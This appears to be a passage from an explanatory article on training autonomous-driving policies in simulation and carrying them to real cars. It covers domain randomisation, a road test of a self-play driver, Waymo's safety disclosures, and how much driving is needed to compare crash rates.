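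A policy trained with noisy measurements learns to leave a margin. If a simulated car sometimes overestimates the distance ahead by two metres, a policy that leaves less than two metres to spare will sometimes crash, so it learns to leave more. *Domain randomisation* extends this idea by varying the properties of the car itself. Suppose a simulator gives each car a braking strength between 0.8 and 1.25 times the normal 6 metres per second squared. From 50 kilometres an hour, a normal car stops 16 metres after it starts braking and the weakest needs 20 metres, so a policy that does not know which car it is driving learns to allow for 20.

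Randomisation fails when real conditions fall outside the range used in training. On a slippery road that cuts braking to 0.6 times normal, the same car needs 27 metres to stop. Engineers could widen the range, but then the policy would drive on dry roads as if they were slippery, unless it could estimate the grip. Wu and colleagues say that randomisation made TerraZero's driver more robust but does not fully close the gap between simulation and reality in tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics.

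Small vehicles do not settle these questions, because a model car at walking pace puts little load on its tyres. Full-size tests could, but they are rare. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) says that most driving policies trained in simulation depend on inputs that no real car has, such as an exact overhead map, and on commands that fit only the simulated vehicle. It converts both, and reports running a CARLA-trained policy on a full-size vehicle with no training on the road. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) transfers a learned policy to a real car by keeping the car close to a virtual one. The real car did stay close, which the paper argues makes the method robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, but it leaves higher speeds to later work. Neither policy was trained by self-play.

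### A self-play driver in real traffic

*DriveZero* briefly describes the clearest road test of a self-play driver so far. Xiaomi's team ran a version of its teacher on a small fleet of vehicles on a crowded urban road. For this version, they turned self-play on, so the policy also controlled some of the surrounding vehicles in training and trained among traffic that reacted more naturally.

The fleet used the object-list approach rather than the camera-only student. On the vehicle, separate software detects other road users, builds a local map and supplies the next points on the route. To prepare the policy for mistakes in this software, the team mixed recorded outputs from the cars' own perception systems into the accurate object lists used in training. This probably prepares the policy better than random noise would, because real perception errors have patterns. A detector may lose a cyclist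 for a whole second, but independent noise rarely hides one for that long. The team also randomised the simulation extensively, but does not list the ranges for the road version.

The result shows that a policy trained with self-play can control a real car in dense traffic, but not how safely. The team published a video without reporting the distance driven or the number of crashes and human interventions. It also did not run a second car with a policy trained without self-play for comparison. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* sets out the Tartu group's plans, but the group has not yet reached this stage.

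### What driverless fleets disclose

Waymo has far more evidence from the road. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, over more than 100 million driverless miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the distance had passed 200 million miles (320 million kilometres) by August 2026.

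Neither post mentions self-play. The 2025 post says that Waymo's driving system learns by reinforcement learning in simulation and also from real driving. Waymo relied heavily on data from human drivers for years, but it now collects mostly driverless data, finds the moments when the car drove badly, generates better alternatives and trains on those. The August post adds that surrounding traffic in the simulator reacts to the car, but doesn't say whether those simulated drivers learned from recordings, from rewards or from copies of the car's own policy.

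Waymo uses some terms that resemble those of multi-agent learning but mean something else. Its "Critic" is a system that reviews driving and flags poor behaviour, not necessarily the network that estimates returns in PPO. Its "teacher" is a large model that trains a smaller one to run on the car's computer. Waymo gives size as the reason for having two models and does not say that the teacher has information unavailable to the student.

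Waymo's safety record also depends on more than the learned driver. Its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, carry detailed maps, and have a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Any of these could prevent a crash that the learned driver would have caused. Waymo may use self-play without saying so, but nothing it has disclosed justifies crediting its safety record to self-play. The company also says no amount of simulation can replace the experience of driving without a person in charge. It has a commercial interest in saying this, since few rivals have that experience, but it also has more data than anyone else to judge by.

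### Evidence that would settle the question

A fair road test would compare two driving policies, one trained with self-play and one without, in identical cars with the same sensors, perception software, safety checks and computing budget. Researchers would randomly assign a policy to each trip and count every contact, not only police-reported crashes.

Crashes are so rare that comparing two drivers' crash rates takes a lot of driving. Suppose one driver crashes every 24,800 kilometres, the San Francisco rate, and another crashes half as often. Each would need to drive about 1.2 million kilometres to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Waymo's fleet, which drives millions of miles a week, could do this in about a week. Ten test cars covering 200 kilometres a day each would need more than three years. Confirming Gigaflow's simulated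 figure would take even longer, since a car would have to drive about 9 million kilometres without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that it has fewer than one every 3 million.

Smaller groups could count more frequent events, such as interventions by the safety driver, hard braking, and overrides of the policy by the safety layer. They could also test the simulator, which takes more than a single successful drive, by running five versions of a driving policy with very different simulated scores on the same streets. If the best version in simulation was also the best on the road, they would have good reason to trust the simulator for comparing the next five.

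Researchers would also need to know why each failure happened. They could rebuild a road incident in the simulator, give the same policy the true positions of everyone involved, and let it drive again. If the policy then avoids the incident, the car's detection was probably at fault. If it fails again, the policy needs more training. If the simulated car moves differently from the real one when given the same commands, the simulated physics is wrong.
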